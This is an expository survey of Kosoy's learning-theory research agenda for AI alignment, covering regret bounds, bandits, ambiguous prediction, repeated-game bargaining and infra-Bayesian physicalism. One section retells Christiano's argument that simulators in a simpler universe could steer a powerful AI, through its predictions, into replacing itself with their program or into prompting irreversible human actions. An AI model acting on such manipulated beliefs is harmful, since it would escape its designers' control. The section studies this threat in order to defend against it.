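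An agent can find a random password only by guessing, so it seems unfair to compare it with one that already knows the password. Kosoy proposes to treat the password as the outcome of chance instead of as something to learn. If the agent has 2^40 hypotheses, one for each password, regret compares it with an agent that knows the right one. The alternative is a single hypothesis, under which the terminal draws a random password before the agent starts. An agent that knew this hypothesis would still have to search, so an agent that searches well has no regret. Every policy has the same expected reward under both descriptions, which differ only in the agent used for comparison.

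A general version must determine which parts of a description count as random. Kosoy borrows a measure called sophistication from algorithmic statistics. One splits the description into a program and its input, whose combined length must be close to the shortest possible. Sophistication is the length of the shortest program that allows this, so it measures the structured information and leaves out the random information in the input. For the terminal, the program describes how such terminals work and the input is the password, so the sophistication stays small however long the password is.

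Kosoy hopes for a regret bound that depends separately on the two kinds of information. To allow for passwords, the bound would have to grow exponentially with the amount of random information. But some random facts are easy to learn. For example, an agent can explore a random maze in far fewer than 2^n steps, where n is the number of bits that describe the maze. Kosoy also suggests a broader bound for families of environments, including environments with arbitrary transition probabilities. This bound would depend on the family's dimension. She has not proved either bound.

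Ronca and De Giacomo avoid the problem in a related setting by assuming that an agent acting at random is likely to reach every state. That assumption fails for the terminal, where random keystrokes produce a given 40-bit password about once in a trillion attempts. Kosoy considers the assumption too restrictive.

### A special case with an efficient learner

Kosoy and Pathak have found an efficient learner for a special case of robust bandits. Options are points in one ball and outcomes are points in another, where each ball can have any dimension, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the option with the average outcome. In Kosoy's master's thesis, these equations could vary with the option in any continuous way. In the special case, changing the option can shift the flat surface of solutions but can't tilt it, which excludes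 the earlier example of a line that turns with the option.

In the simplest case, the option x and the outcome y are single numbers, and a hypothesis could be, for example, that y is 0.5x on average. The points (1, x, y) that satisfy this lie on a plane through the origin of three-dimensional space. In higher dimensions, each hypothesis corresponds to a flat subspace through the origin, which the learner has to find. If the learner could observe average outcomes, each new one would reveal a direction in this subspace. Because it sees only random outcomes, it keeps an ellipsoid that grows along the directions for which it has evidence. Kosoy and Pathak's simpler algorithm works in blocks of n rounds.

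1. The ellipsoid starts as a ball of radius 1/√n around the origin.
2. For each option x, the learner considers the average outcomes y for which (1, x, y) lies in the ellipsoid. If some option has no such outcome, the learner picks that option. Otherwise it picks the option whose lowest reward over these outcomes is highest.
3. It repeats this option for n rounds and averages the outcomes.
4. If the average gives a point outside the ellipsoid, it stretches the ellipsoid to include that point. Then it returns to step 2.

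The ellipsoid leaves out outcomes the learner has no evidence for, so the learner is optimistic about what the adversary can do. If the adversary never uses some of its freedom, the learner never finds out about that freedom and loses nothing.

Each stretch increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so the number of blocks that end in a stretch grows only as the logarithm of n. Each of these blocks may add regret of up to order n. In all other blocks, the learner had already allowed for the average outcome, so the average reward is at most about 1/√n below V*, and the block adds about √n to the regret. There are T/n blocks, so the total regret is of order n + T/√n, ignoring logarithms and factors that depend on the problem. The best choice of n is about T^(2/3). For a million rounds, this gives blocks of 10,000 rounds, and both terms are 10,000.

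This learner wastes time by finishing every block, even when the outcomes quickly turn out to be far from what it expected. The improved version replaces the boundary of the ellipsoid with a penalty, much like the one in Hansen and Sargent's robust control. It picks the option with the highest score, where the score of x is the minimum, over all outcomes y, of

r(x, y) + λ·p(x, y).

Here p is the squared distance of (1, x, y) from the origin, measured in units of the ellipsoid's radius in that direction. After every round, the learner computes p for the average outcome so far, and it ends the block once p times the number of rounds in the block reaches 1. If p stays near 0.5, the block ends after two rounds, and if p stays near 0.01, it lasts about a hundred. A block of n rounds adds at most about λ + n/λ to the regret, and the number of blocks grows only as the logarithm of T. Setting λ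 to √T therefore gives regret of order √T, again up to logarithms. For a million rounds, the two terms are now about 1,000 each.

No learner can do much better, because stochastic linear bandits are a special case in which regret of order √T is unavoidable. Kosoy and Pathak report that they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly by themselves, and that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, improved it to √T from their notes.

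To run in polynomial time, the learner must also find the option with the highest score efficiently. Each option's score is itself a minimum over outcomes. Kosoy and Pathak use duality to turn this inner minimum into a maximum, so the learner can solve both problems together. For the improved learner, this gives a quadratic problem with six quadratic constraints in any number of dimensions. Balls are convenient here because a single quadratic inequality describes a ball in any dimension. Daniel Bienstock proved that an algorithm can solve such problems to any desired accuracy in polynomial time if the number of constraints is fixed.

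### Small changes that make learning hard

Several small extensions of this case are NP-hard. Kosoy and Pathak first show that an efficient learner could be used to plan efficiently. To find a good option under a known hypothesis, one can simulate the worst adversary the hypothesis allows, run the learner against it, and pick one of the learner's choices at random. If the learner has low regret, this choice is probably close to the best. Learning is therefore NP-hard wherever planning is.

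Suppose the options form a cube instead of a ball, so that each option is a list of n numbers between −1 and 1. Each number belongs to one point in a network of n points, some of which are connected by lines. For each line, the hypothesis fixes one coordinate of the average outcome, in proportion to the difference between the numbers at the line's two ends. The reward is one further coordinate, which the adversary makes as low as the ball of outcomes allows. The further the other coordinates are from zero, the less the adversary can lower the reward, so the learner does best when the differences are large.

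The best option therefore assigns 1 to some points and −1 to the rest, with as many lines as possible between the two groups. Finding this division is an NP-hard problem called MAX-CUT. For a triangle, the best division separates one point from the other two, which cuts two of the three lines. But a network of n points has about 2^n divisions, and nobody knows an efficient way to find the best one in general.

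MAX-CUT also makes planning hard if the options form a ball and the outcomes form a simplex, the shape made up of all probability distributions over a finite list. Problems with a finite list of possible outcomes are very common, so the restriction to balls is serious. If the options form a simplex and the outcomes a ball, learning is easy, because the learner only needs to consider the corners, and a simplex in d dimensions has d + 1 of them, compared with 2^d for a cube.

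Planning is also NP-hard when the options and outcomes both form balls, if the choice of option can change the angle of the equations' solution surface. Kosoy's thesis allows such equations, so no efficient algorithm can cover its whole setting unless every problem in NP has an efficient randomized algorithm, which most computer scientists doubt.

Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In another of Kosoy and Pathak's examples, each option and each hypothesis is a group of k points out of n. If the true hypothesis is the group U, each outcome marks every pair of points within U, and the adversary decides which other pairs are marked. The reward is the share of pairs within the learner's chosen group that are marked. An agent that knew U would choose it and always get a reward of 1. But the adversary can mark the same pairs in every round, so that they form a network in which U is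 hard to find. The learner then gets no new information after the first round. To achieve low regret, it must find k points that are all connected to one another, which is NP-hard in general.

In 2023, Kosoy guessed that a prior that allows efficient learning is harder to find than one that allows efficient planning, and this example supports her guess. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so some algorithm might still be fast on the problems an agent meets. But even the solved case is far from a frugal universal prior, because it has no states and linear equations between points in two balls describe very little of the world.

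### Predictions with several labels

An agent might handle a complicated world by building its model one part at a time. To do this, it needs a way to judge a partial model. Infra-Bayesianism provides one, but the worst-case rule ties that judgment closely to the agent's reward. In a post introducing *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy explains that she wanted a notion of partial model that depends less on the reward.

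*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) replaces rewards with predictions. A hypothesis assigns each situation a set of possible labels, and the learner also predicts a set of labels. One example is a program that compresses a file written in an unknown programming language and must learn which symbols can come next. In Python, if a file starts with "2=", the next symbol must be another "=". After "2==", it could be "3" or "x", but not "#".

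A prediction α is correct if y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x), where y is the actual label and h*(x) is the set of labels that the true hypothesis allows in situation x. The learner makes an overconfidence mistake if α leaves out y, and an underconfidence mistake if α includes a label that the true hypothesis rules out. For example, a learner that predicts "3" or "x" after "2==" is overconfident if the next symbol is "y", and one whose prediction includes "#" is underconfident.

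The learner receives only the actual label, so it may never get evidence that it was underconfident. Suppose one customer of a shop buys something on every visit, and any other customer may or may not buy. The learner isn't told who the reliable customer is. If it always predicts "buys or doesn't buy", it makes a mistake at each of that customer's visits, and the labels never reveal this. If it predicts "buys" for everyone who has bought on every visit so far, each new customer can cause one wrong prediction.

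With 10,000 visits in total, the learner can compromise by predicting "buys" only for customers who bought on each of their first 100 visits. It then makes at most 100 underconfidence mistakes about the reliable customer. Each overconfidence mistake requires 100 earlier visits by the same customer, so the learner makes fewer than 100 of them. Kosoy's lower bound shows that any learner can be forced into at least 100 mistakes in this example.

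Kosoy proves that, with finitely many labels, the best learner's worst-case number of mistakes in N rounds can grow in only three ways. Depending on the class of hypotheses, it is bounded by a constant, grows as √N up to logarithmic factors, or equals N. Ordinary online learning has no √N case. The same three rates occur in apple tasting, where a learner labels each item 0 or 1 and learns the truth only after answering 1. She shows that every apple-tasting problem corresponds to an ambiguous one with the same best mistake bound. The possibility of underconfidence also makes finite classes harder to learn. With 1,000 hypotheses, the best learner makes at most about 10 mistakes in the ordinary setting but may make 999 in the ambiguous one.

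Kosoy published this work at the 2026 Conference on Learning Theory. She counts the learner's mistakes but leaves open how much computation the learner needs. Her optimal algorithm compares every possible set of labels in every round, which means more than a billion sets for 30 labels. She also assumes that one of the hypotheses is true.

In the post, Kosoy says she has unpublished results showing that her measure of a class's complexity behaves well under certain ways of splitting the class into parts. But her attempts to derive efficient algorithms for composing models "haven't produced much so far". She is now more optimistic about other approaches. The work on robust reinforcement learning also suggests to her that an easier version, with only one predicted label, would be more natural.

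### Languages for describing the world

AIXI describes its hypotheses as computer programs. A frugal prior would need a language that, like a programming language, can combine simple parts into complicated models, but that also keeps planning feasible. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* discusses three candidates as they stood in 2023.

Compositional polytope-MDPs build large Markov decision processes from smaller ones with two operations. One combines processes that don't interact, and the other arranges processes into a hierarchy of time scales. An algorithm can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description, even if the number of joint states is enormous. The hierarchy also offers a way to formalize instrumental values, the things an agent wants as a means to something else. Kosoy had no regret bounds for this language, and two operations are not many for describing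 a world in which most things interact. She wanted to add more operations and create an infra-Bayesian version.

String machines are automata built from string diagrams, a graphical notation from category theory. They can describe Markov decision processes, and one version can describe any computer program. That version is too expressive for a frugal language, but Kosoy sees natural ways to limit it. Researchers still had to work out how expressive the limited versions are and find algorithms for planning and learning with them.

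Infra-Bayesian logic combines logic with probability. In ordinary logic, a predicate such as "is red" corresponds to the set of things that are red. In infra-Bayesian logic, it corresponds to an infradistribution, which makes the language well suited to hypotheses with sets of transition probabilities. Kosoy prefers a higher-order version, but technical difficulties have kept her from fully defining what its formulas mean. A first-order version has a complete definition but seems less natural for describing an agent's environment. There are also hints that the simplest version, propositional infra-Bayesian logic, is computationally easier than classical propositional logic.

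Kosoy finds it plausible that deep learning systems such as transformers, the networks behind current language models, already learn with something like a frugal universal prior. If so, a rigorous theory of deep learning might reveal what that prior is. She gives this route low priority because many academics already work on it and a breakthrough could make AI systems more capable. She still thinks alignment researchers can reasonably work on it if they are well placed to do so and disciplined enough to keep dangerous results to themselves.

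### Learning about computations by running them

A metacognitive agent can act on the world and observe it, and it can also run any program and observe its output. This lets it learn about computations and connect them to its beliefs about the world. Suppose the agent must decide whether a bridge will bear its weight. Walking onto a weak bridge would be a trap, but the agent can simulate the collapse as many times as it likes.

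Kosoy assumes that running most programs does no irreversible harm, so an agent that survives long enough can learn most facts about computations by trial and error, even though the outside world contains traps. It can then use these facts to approximate a Bayes-optimal policy, which is NP-hard to compute directly. Even a Bayes-optimal agent may still choose wrongly between Heaven and Hell.

Metacognition might also help with nonrealizability. Unlike an ordinary agent, a metacognitive agent can adopt the hypothesis that the world follows a certain program even if it can't compute everything the program will do. It is then uncertain about the results of computations. No agent can have a complete and correct hypothesis about all such results, because no program can determine the output of every other program. So the agent would still need partial hypotheses about computations, such as infra-Bayesian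 ones.

One starting point is research on how to learn automata, which are simple machines with finitely many states. Known algorithms can identify an automaton with a number of queries polynomial in its size. In each query, the learner either runs the automaton on an input of its choice or proposes a complete description and receives a counterexample if the description is wrong. A metacognitive agent can make the first kind of query by running a program. It has nobody to ask for counterexamples, but if it must keep predicting the outputs of programs, every wrong prediction serves as one, and the number of wrong predictions is then polynomial too. Kosoy would like the number of queries to depend on the length of the automaton's description as a string machine, which can be much smaller than the number of states.

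Logical induction, the approach Demski preferred, also deals with uncertainty about computations, but Kosoy has several objections to using it on its own. It guarantees that an agent's beliefs become reasonable, whereas she wants guarantees about how well the agent achieves its goals. Its guarantees hold only in the limit, without useful rates of convergence. It learns from a fixed sequence of theorems, which she expects to be astronomically inefficient, while a metacognitive agent would choose which programs to run. A metacognitive agent could arguably also use what it learns to improve its own learning, which a logical inductor doesn't do.

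Kosoy hopes metacognitive agents will have these advantages. Logical induction has an algorithm and proofs, while her 2023 overview offers only starting points for research on metacognitive agents.

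## Repeated games between learning agents

A learning agent's environment may contain another agent that is learning about the first. Kosoy wants guarantees for this case because an AI will deal with its user and perhaps with other AIs, and because uncertainty about a user's goals can be treated as bargaining between possible users. A standard test is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. The table lists agent 1's reward first.

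| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1 defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Infra-Bayesianism already handles two-player zero-sum games, in which one agent's gain is the other's loss. Suppose each agent cared only about its lead over the other. Exploiting the other would then be worth 3, being exploited −3, and the remaining outcomes 0. An agent that treats its opponent as Murphy defects, because this guarantees at least 0. If both defect, each gets exactly 0. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither agent could gain by changing its strategy while the other's stayed the same. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, two infra-Bayesian agents always converge to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games if they can randomize and have the right hypotheses.

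With the original rewards, the same reasoning leads both agents to defect. If the opponent might do anything, defecting guarantees 1 and cooperating guarantees 0. Each agent therefore gets 1, when both could have had 2. Neither has any regret under this hypothesis, since 1 is all it guarantees. *Fixed points in mortal population games* points out that an agent can secure this amount by learning only its own rewards and nothing about the other agent.

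Nash equilibrium doesn't settle what patient agents should do instead. Almost any feasible pair of average rewards above 1 can arise in some equilibrium of the repeated game, a result called the folk theorem. Kosoy would like agents to reach a Pareto-efficient outcome, where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Mutual cooperation meets this standard, unlike mutual defection. She is unsure whether learning agents should be expected to follow classical game theory at all, or whether a theory of such cooperation has to build on it.

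### Strangers and simple strategies

In each round of a population game, one agent from each of several large populations joins a game with strangers. This removes the main reason for cooperating, which is that the same opponent may return the favor. *Fixed points in mortal population games*, by a student of Kosoy's, adds death to this model. After each round, each agent dies with probability 1 − γ, and a newcomer without memories takes its place.

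The post proves that for any policies there is a distribution of histories that stays the same from round to round. In it, a share (1 − γ)γ^t of each population has played exactly t rounds. The distributions with these ages form a compact convex set, and one round of play maps this set continuously to itself, so a standard fixed-point theorem applies. At a fixed point, an agent's opponents are independent draws from an unchanging population, so even a simple learner that expects future opponents to resemble past ones will find its best response. As γ approaches 1, the fixed points therefore approach Nash equilibria of the single-round game, which here means that everyone defects. It is still an open question whether populations that start elsewhere move toward a fixed point.

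Kosoy's next approach returns to a fixed pair of agents but restricts them to simple strategies. Each strategy consists of a first move and a fixed reply to each possible last move by the opponent. The eight such strategies include always-defect and tit-for-tat. Each agent picks one for the whole game with probability proportional to exp(λU), where U is the strategy's expected total reward (the discounted sum without the factor 1 − γ). The agents are in a logit equilibrium when each agent's probabilities satisfy this rule given the other's.

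Let γ be 0.9999, so that about 10,000 rounds matter, and λ be 0.01. Against an opponent that always defects, always-defect earns 10,000 and tit-for-tat earns 9,999, because it does worse only in the first round. The agent therefore picks the two about equally often. But against an opponent that picks each strategy half the time, always-defect earns about 10,001 and tit-for-tat about 15,000, since two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout. The agent is then about 5 × 10^21 times as likely to pick tit-for-tat as always-defect. So mutual defection, although a Nash equilibrium, is not a logit equilibrium here.

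The argument works only if λ is much smaller than 1, so that losing one round hardly matters, and much larger than 1 − γ, so that a small loss in every round matters a lot. Kosoy argues that in this range, the probability that the agents cooperate forever approaches 1. Some agents may cooperate unconditionally, which does as well as tit-for-tat when the opponent plays tit-for-tat, but if this became too common, other agents would do better by exploiting them. She conjectures that in every repeated game, logit equilibria of finite-state strategies approach Pareto efficiency if the strategies can have enough states. Even if this is true, one would still have to show that learning agents reach such an equilibrium.

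### Playing against copies

Suppose instead that the agents are exact copies and don't randomize. Each learns that the other always makes the same move as it does, so cooperating yields a payoff of 2 and defecting yields 1. Even a simple learning algorithm then settles on cooperation.

If the copies play different roles, their moves may differ, but each can still treat the other as a predictor of its policy, like Omega in Newcomb's problem. Kosoy calls the resulting hypothesis the clone law. Murphy must predict what the agent would do in every role before chance assigns the roles, so it can't safely mispredict the agent's move in any of them. The best policy maximizes the sum of the rewards in each role, weighted by the agent's prior probability of playing that role.

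Let w be the prior probability of being agent 1. Mutual cooperation has an expected payoff of 2, while defecting as agent 1 and cooperating as agent 2 has an expected payoff of 3w. The copies therefore cooperate if w is between 1/3 and 2/3. If w is 0.75, agent 2 cooperates in every round while agent 1 defects, so agent 2 gets 0, although it could guarantee itself 1 by defecting. It keeps cooperating even after learning its role, because infra-Bayesian agents don't reverse their plans.

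Both outcomes are Pareto-efficient, and the prior selects between them. Kosoy says the prior can be regarded as defining a "notion of fairness". But experience can't correct an unfair prior, because nothing the agent observes reveals how likely each role was. The clone law is also hard to learn, because its state has to record Murphy's prediction of the agent's whole policy, and no finite number of states is enough for that. Kosoy hopes to extend the approach to agents that are similar but not identical, by showing that close priors lead to close policies, but this is a research proposal without a general proof.

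### Haggling

In *Infra-Bayesian haggling* (2024), Hanna Gabor develops an idea of Kosoy's for agents that may have different priors and hypotheses. Each agent knows its own rewards but not necessarily the other's, and starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the other behaves.

1. It discards every hypothesis that its experience contradicts.
2. Among the rest, it finds those that promise the highest reward in the worst case, and draws one of them according to its prior.
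3. It follows the best policy for that hypothesis until an observation contradicts it, then returns to step 1.

The agent is optimistic about hypotheses, as in the IUCB algorithm for bandits. Each hypothesis, such as "the other plays tit-for-tat", is a finite-state machine that specifies which moves the other agent might make, without giving their probabilities. The list always includes the hypothesis that anything can happen. No observation can contradict it, and under it the agent can guarantee itself a payoff of 1.

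Cooperation is made possible by password hypotheses, such as "after I play cooperate, defect, defect, the other will cooperate for as long as I do". Such a hypothesis allows any moves by the other agent until the agent holding it has entered the password. The other agent need not know of any password, and the hypothesis survives if that agent happens to start cooperating at the right moment.

An agent's demand is the average reward it would get if its current hypothesis were true. Both agents start with a demand of 3, expecting to defect while the other cooperates. Both defect, so the first round contradicts both hypotheses. They try other hypotheses with a reward of 3 or nearly 3, perhaps ones in which the other agent cooperates after a password, and these fail too. As the agents run out of high-reward hypotheses, they turn to ones in which they sometimes cooperate, and their demands fall.

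An agent that averages a payoff of x, where x is at least 2, leaves the other at most 6 − 2x. Two agents can't both get 2.5, for example, because if one does, the other gets at most 1. If the agents are similar, their demands fall at about the same rate until both reach 2. Each then tries passwords that lead to mutual cooperation. If they have enough passwords of varied lengths, they will plausibly each finish one at the same time. From then on, each sees the other cooperate, which contradicts neither agent's hypothesis, so they cooperate forever.

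If agent 1 has somewhat fewer ambitious hypotheses, its demand falls faster. The agents might settle when agent 1 demands 1.6 and agent 2 demands 2.2. A five-round cycle satisfies both demands if the agents cooperate in four rounds and agent 2 exploits agent 1 in the fifth. If the priors are very different, agent 1's demand may fall all the way to 1 while agent 2 still demands too much. Agent 1 might then accept an average of 1 while agent 2 gets 2.5. Gabor thinks it more likely that agent 1 adopts the simple hypothesis that anything can happen and defects forever, which leaves both with 1.

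### What is proved

Gabor proves a guarantee for a single agent. If one of its hypotheses is true, then in the limit as γ approaches 1, its reward is at least what that hypothesis promises. The agent always follows the hypothesis with the highest promise among those not yet contradicted, so each false hypothesis it follows promises at least as much as the true one. While such a hypothesis fits the observations, most of the agent's steps form loops that start and end in the same state of the hypothesis. The average reward in a loop can't be much below the promise, because otherwise the other agent could repeat the loop forever and break the promise without contradicting the hypothesis. The agent can fall further below the promise only in the limited number of steps outside the loops.

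The total shortfall is at most 3(1 − γ)·M·N²·R, where M is the number of hypotheses, N is the largest number of states in any of them, and R is the range of rewards. With 1,000 hypotheses of up to ten states each and rewards from 0 to 3, this bound falls below 0.01 once the agent looks ahead about 90 million rounds. Gabor extends the limit result to the infinite class of all such hypotheses by letting the agent's list of hypotheses grow as γ approaches 1.

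The theorem requires hypotheses to be resettable, meaning the agent can always get back to the starting state. Tit-for-tat is resettable. An agent that has tit-for-tat among its hypotheses and meets a tit-for-tat player will therefore average 2 in the limit, after some failed attempts to get more. An opponent that cooperates until the first defection and then defects forever is not resettable. Against it, the haggling agent defects in the first round and can never again get more than 1 per round.

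When two hagglers meet, the only hypothesis sure to be true is that anything can happen, so the theorem guarantees each of them a value of only 1. The cooperative outcome is only conjectured. For games with a single Pareto-efficient outcome, Gabor conjectures that the agents find it with a probability that approaches 1 as their hypotheses are allowed more states. The conjecture assumes that password hypotheses keep at least a fixed share of each agent's prior and vary enough in length. For all two-player games, she conjectures that play ends either close to a Pareto-efficient outcome or with one agent at its guaranteed value and the other responding as well as it can.

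The prisoner's dilemma adds difficulties that the first conjecture doesn't cover. By the time the demands become compatible, the agents may have used up many of the passwords they need. If the agreement involves taking turns, they must also start their cycles in sync. Gabor suggests hypotheses that tolerate small deviations. Kosoy later reviewed the post, describing her own review as hardly impartial, and wrote that for convergence there is "not even a rigorous conjecture at present".

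### Different designs and stubborn agents

Hagglers don't need a common prior and, unlike agents with reflective oracles, they don't have to agree on a fixed point in advance. But the argument for cooperation applies only if both players use this kind of optimistic algorithm and have plenty of password hypotheses. An opponent that defects at random in one percent of rounds fits only the hypothesis that allows anything, because the others don't include probabilities. The haggler may then end up defecting against an opponent that almost always cooperates. Gabor hopes to extend the method to hypotheses with credal sets, which would require a statistical test for rejecting a hypothesis.

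A stubborn agent can gain from haggling, at some risk. In the example with demands of 1.6 and 2.2, agent 2 did better than under equal cooperation only because it had more ambitious hypotheses to work through, so designers have a reason to add such hypotheses. If both designers do this, the advantage disappears and agreement takes longer. If one agent goes much further than the other, both may end up with a payoff of 1.

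An agent benefits more reliably from stubbornness when the other agent's best response is to give in. Gabor considers two friends who prefer different pubs but would rather be together than apart. Two hagglers end up dividing their evenings between the pubs. If one friend always goes to the pub they prefer, the other learns to go there too.

Unlike haggling, Nash bargaining does not depend on the agents' hypotheses. It picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the agents' gains over what they would get without an agreement. With mutual defection as the fallback, equal cooperation has a product of 1 × 1 = 1, while the outcome with rewards of 1.6 and 2.2 has 0.6 × 1.2 = 0.72. Nash bargaining therefore picks equal cooperation, as similar hagglers are expected to do. Doubling all of one agent's rewards changes neither method's result, because it doubles every product in Nash bargaining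 and leaves a haggler's ranking of its own hypotheses unchanged. Applying Nash's rule requires knowing both agents' rewards and the fallback, whereas a haggler needs to know only its own rewards. The drawback of haggling is that the division depends on which agent runs out of ambitious hypotheses first, which is unrelated to fairness.

With three or more agents, haggling can also be inefficient. In one of Gabor's examples, Alice, Bob and Charlie each ask for 1, 2 or 3. They get what they ask for if the requests are 3, 3 and 1, or 1, 1 and 3, in that order. If Alice and Bob both ask for 2, they get it and Charlie gets nothing. Otherwise, everyone gets nothing. All three start by asking for 3. If they lower their requests at the same rate, Alice and Bob reach 2 together and stop there, although rewards of 3, 3 and 1 would have been better for all three. Kosoy doesn't know whether games with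 more than two players always have at least one efficient outcome at which haggling could stop.

It is also unclear whether an agreement would last if the agents kept learning. Gabor's agents have a fixed list of hypotheses for each γ, so they eventually stop trying to do better. An agent that kept adding hypotheses would occasionally break a good arrangement to test a more ambitious one, which could contradict the other agent's hypothesis. She hopes that the agents would settle again each time, using longer passwords.

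In December 2024, Kosoy wrote that haggling "currently seems like the most promising direction" for multi-agent systems. In her review, she notes that "aspiration-based" learning algorithms, such as one by Crandall and Goodrich from 2013, rest on somewhat similar ideas. She sees two ways to complete the theory. Researchers could adopt the outcome of haggling as a goal in itself and look for efficient algorithms that reach it, or they could show that this outcome follows from standards that a single agent should meet anyway, such as robust regret bounds. The regret bounds that she and Appel published in 2025 don't yet achieve the second, since they guarantee only the worst-case value.

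## An agent that must find itself in the universe: infra-Bayesian physicalism

All the agents described so far are Cartesian. Their hypotheses concern their own actions and observations, as if they stood outside the world and exchanged messages with it. A real AI is a program on a physical computer that people built and can modify or unplug. Naturalized induction is the problem of how an agent should learn about a world that contains it. Kosoy credits the name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In 2021 she and Appel proposed infra-Bayesian physicalism as a solution.

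A Cartesian agent cannot use the laws of physics alone as a hypothesis, because they describe particles and fields and don't refer to its camera. It also needs bridge rules, which specify where the agent is in the universe, how the fields there produce pixel values, and how its commands move its motors. AIXI's fourth problem arises because its prior penalizes the length of these rules as well as the length of the physical laws.

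One could reply that the bridge rules may take up only a kilobyte, and that a predictor like Solomonoff's would learn them after a modest number of mistakes. Kosoy and Appel answer that practical learners can need far more data than a hypothesis's length suggests, as the password terminal showed. They also think a Cartesian agent weighs some hypotheses wrongly no matter how much data it has.

On AXRP, Kosoy gives the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera. The AI might consider the hypothesis that ordinary physics holds until every pixel is black, and then a constant of nature changes. For a Cartesian agent, this hypothesis is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, because "all pixels are black" is a short description. Describing the same exception in the language of physics would require singling out one camera among all the objects in the universe, so a physicist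 would dismiss it at once.

A Cartesian agent also can't reason about its own origins. The theory of evolution explains why people exist, and this counts in its favor. A Cartesian agent takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count such an explanation as evidence for a theory.

### When a simulation is the simpler hypothesis

Paul Christiano has argued that bridge rules also leave such an agent open to attack. As Kosoy retells it on AXRP, a simplicity prior includes universes with simple physics, and some of these contain intelligent beings who want to influence our universe. They know that people here are building a powerful AI, so they simulate what it observes. They write the simulated observations into something easy to point to in their physics, such as the spins of certain particles.

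The AI can now explain its observations either by ordinary physics with long, arbitrary bridge rules or by the beings' physics with a short rule for reading off the spins. If the second explanation is 100 bits shorter, the prior favors it by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30. Both explanations fit everything the AI has seen, so its observations do not correct this preference.

The simulators then control what the AI expects. When they choose, the simulation departs from our world. It might predict that something terrible will happen unless the AI replaces itself with a particular program, and that something wonderful will happen if it does. The AI complies, and by the time its next observation refutes the simulation hypothesis, the new program is already running. Daniel Filan mentions a variant in which any departure from a prescribed policy leads to disaster, so the AI never departs from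 it and never learns that the threat was empty. An AI that only makes forecasts isn't safe either, because the simulators can choose a forecast that will lead people to do something irreversible.

Kosoy admits that the argument sounds absurd, but she finds it more convincing the more she thinks about it. Her figure of 100 bits is only an illustration. The argument works only if the simulators' physics and reading rule are together shorter to describe than our physics and its bridge rules, and that depends on universes nobody can inspect. The AI must also understand the simulators well enough to predict what they would show it, so the argument mainly concerns very capable systems.

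Physicalism removes the bridge rules and with them the main advantage of the simulation hypothesis. Kosoy and Appel expect that the malign hypotheses would then no longer be overwhelmingly more probable than the true one, and that an agent could protect itself by requiring some agreement among its leading hypotheses. They don't claim that this rules out attacks. Kosoy also conjectures that physicalist agents in the same universe would come to agree, which is relevant to the alignment proposal in a later section.

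### Physics and computations in one hypothesis

A physicalist agent describes the universe without taking any point of view, then looks for places where its own program is running. If the universe runs the program on a certain input, the agent can expect to observe that input. To make this precise, Kosoy and Appel needed to define what it means for a universe to run a program.

Infra-Bayesian physicalism starts from the metacognitive agents described earlier, which can run programs on a computer and are uncertain about what those programs will output. A physicalist hypothesis has three parts.

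1. Γ is the set of computational universes. Each member y assigns an output to every program on a fixed list. With two programs that each output one bit, there are four such assignments. Only one assignment is correct, but the agent can't run everything and so has to consider many. Programs that never halt get an output too, which does no harm because the agent will never see evidence about it.
2. Φ is the set of possible states (or whole histories) of the physical universe. Each hypothesis has its own Φ, so one may describe the world with atoms and another with tennis balls.
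3. Θ is a joint belief about the two. It is a supracontribution (a set of weightings that may add up to less than 1, as in Gelb's treatment of Newcomb's problem) over pairs (y, x), where y is in Γ and x is in Φ. At least one member must have weights that add up to exactly 1.

The belief has to be joint because the physical world contains evidence about computations. Someone who has just started a long calculation on a computer doesn't know its result or what number will appear on the screen, but does know that the two will be equal.

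### The bridge transform

The bridge transform takes Θ and adds a third variable, α, the set of computational universes consistent with the physical state. If a program outputs 7 in every computational universe in α, that output is a physical fact, and the physical universe has run the program. If the program's output differs between computational universes in α, the physical state doesn't determine the output.

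The transform, written Br(Θ), contains every contribution θ over triples (y, α, x) that meets two conditions.

1. θ gives weight only to triples in which y belongs to α.
2. For every function s from Γ to Γ, pr[χ·(s × id)∗θ] is a member of Θ.

In the second condition, (s × id)∗ replaces y by s(y) in every triple and leaves α and x unchanged. The factor χ is 1 if s(y) belongs to α and 0 otherwise, so it deletes every triple in which the replacement contradicts the physical facts. Finally, pr drops α, leaving weights on pairs of a computational universe and a physical state. The condition therefore requires the result to agree with the original hypothesis under any change to the outputs of programs that the physical facts leave open.

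Suppose there is one program with a one-bit output, and the physical universe is a single bit. In the copying universe, the physical bit always equals the program's output, while in the constant universe it is always 0. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty about the output in both cases. The table shows which triples can have weight in the transform.

| Output y | Outputs left open, α | Physical bit x | Copying universe | Constant universe |
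|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | {0} | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| 0 | {0, 1} | 0 | No | Yes |
| 1 | {1} | 1 | Yes | No |
| 1 | {0, 1} | 1 | No | No |
| 1 | {1} | 0 | No | Yes |
| 1 | {0, 1} | 0 | No | Yes |

In the second row, let s be the function that changes every output to 1. Since 1 belongs to α, χ keeps the triple, and the result is the pair with output 1 and physical bit 0. The triple fails the test in the copying universe, which doesn't allow this pair, but passes in the constant universe, which does. In the first row, the same s produces an output that is not in α, so χ removes the triple. The empty weighting that remains belongs to every supracontribution, because lowering a member's weights always gives another member.

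In the copying universe, α therefore always contains only the actual output, so the universe certainly runs the program. In the constant universe, α may contain both outputs, so we can't conclude that the program runs.

In an intermediate case, the physical bit equals the output with probability 0.9. The bit is then 0 with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and with probability 0.1 if the output is 1, and these two distributions overlap by 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The universe behaves as if it copied the output with probability 0.8 and otherwise tossed a fair coin. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest possible probability that such a universe doesn't run the program.

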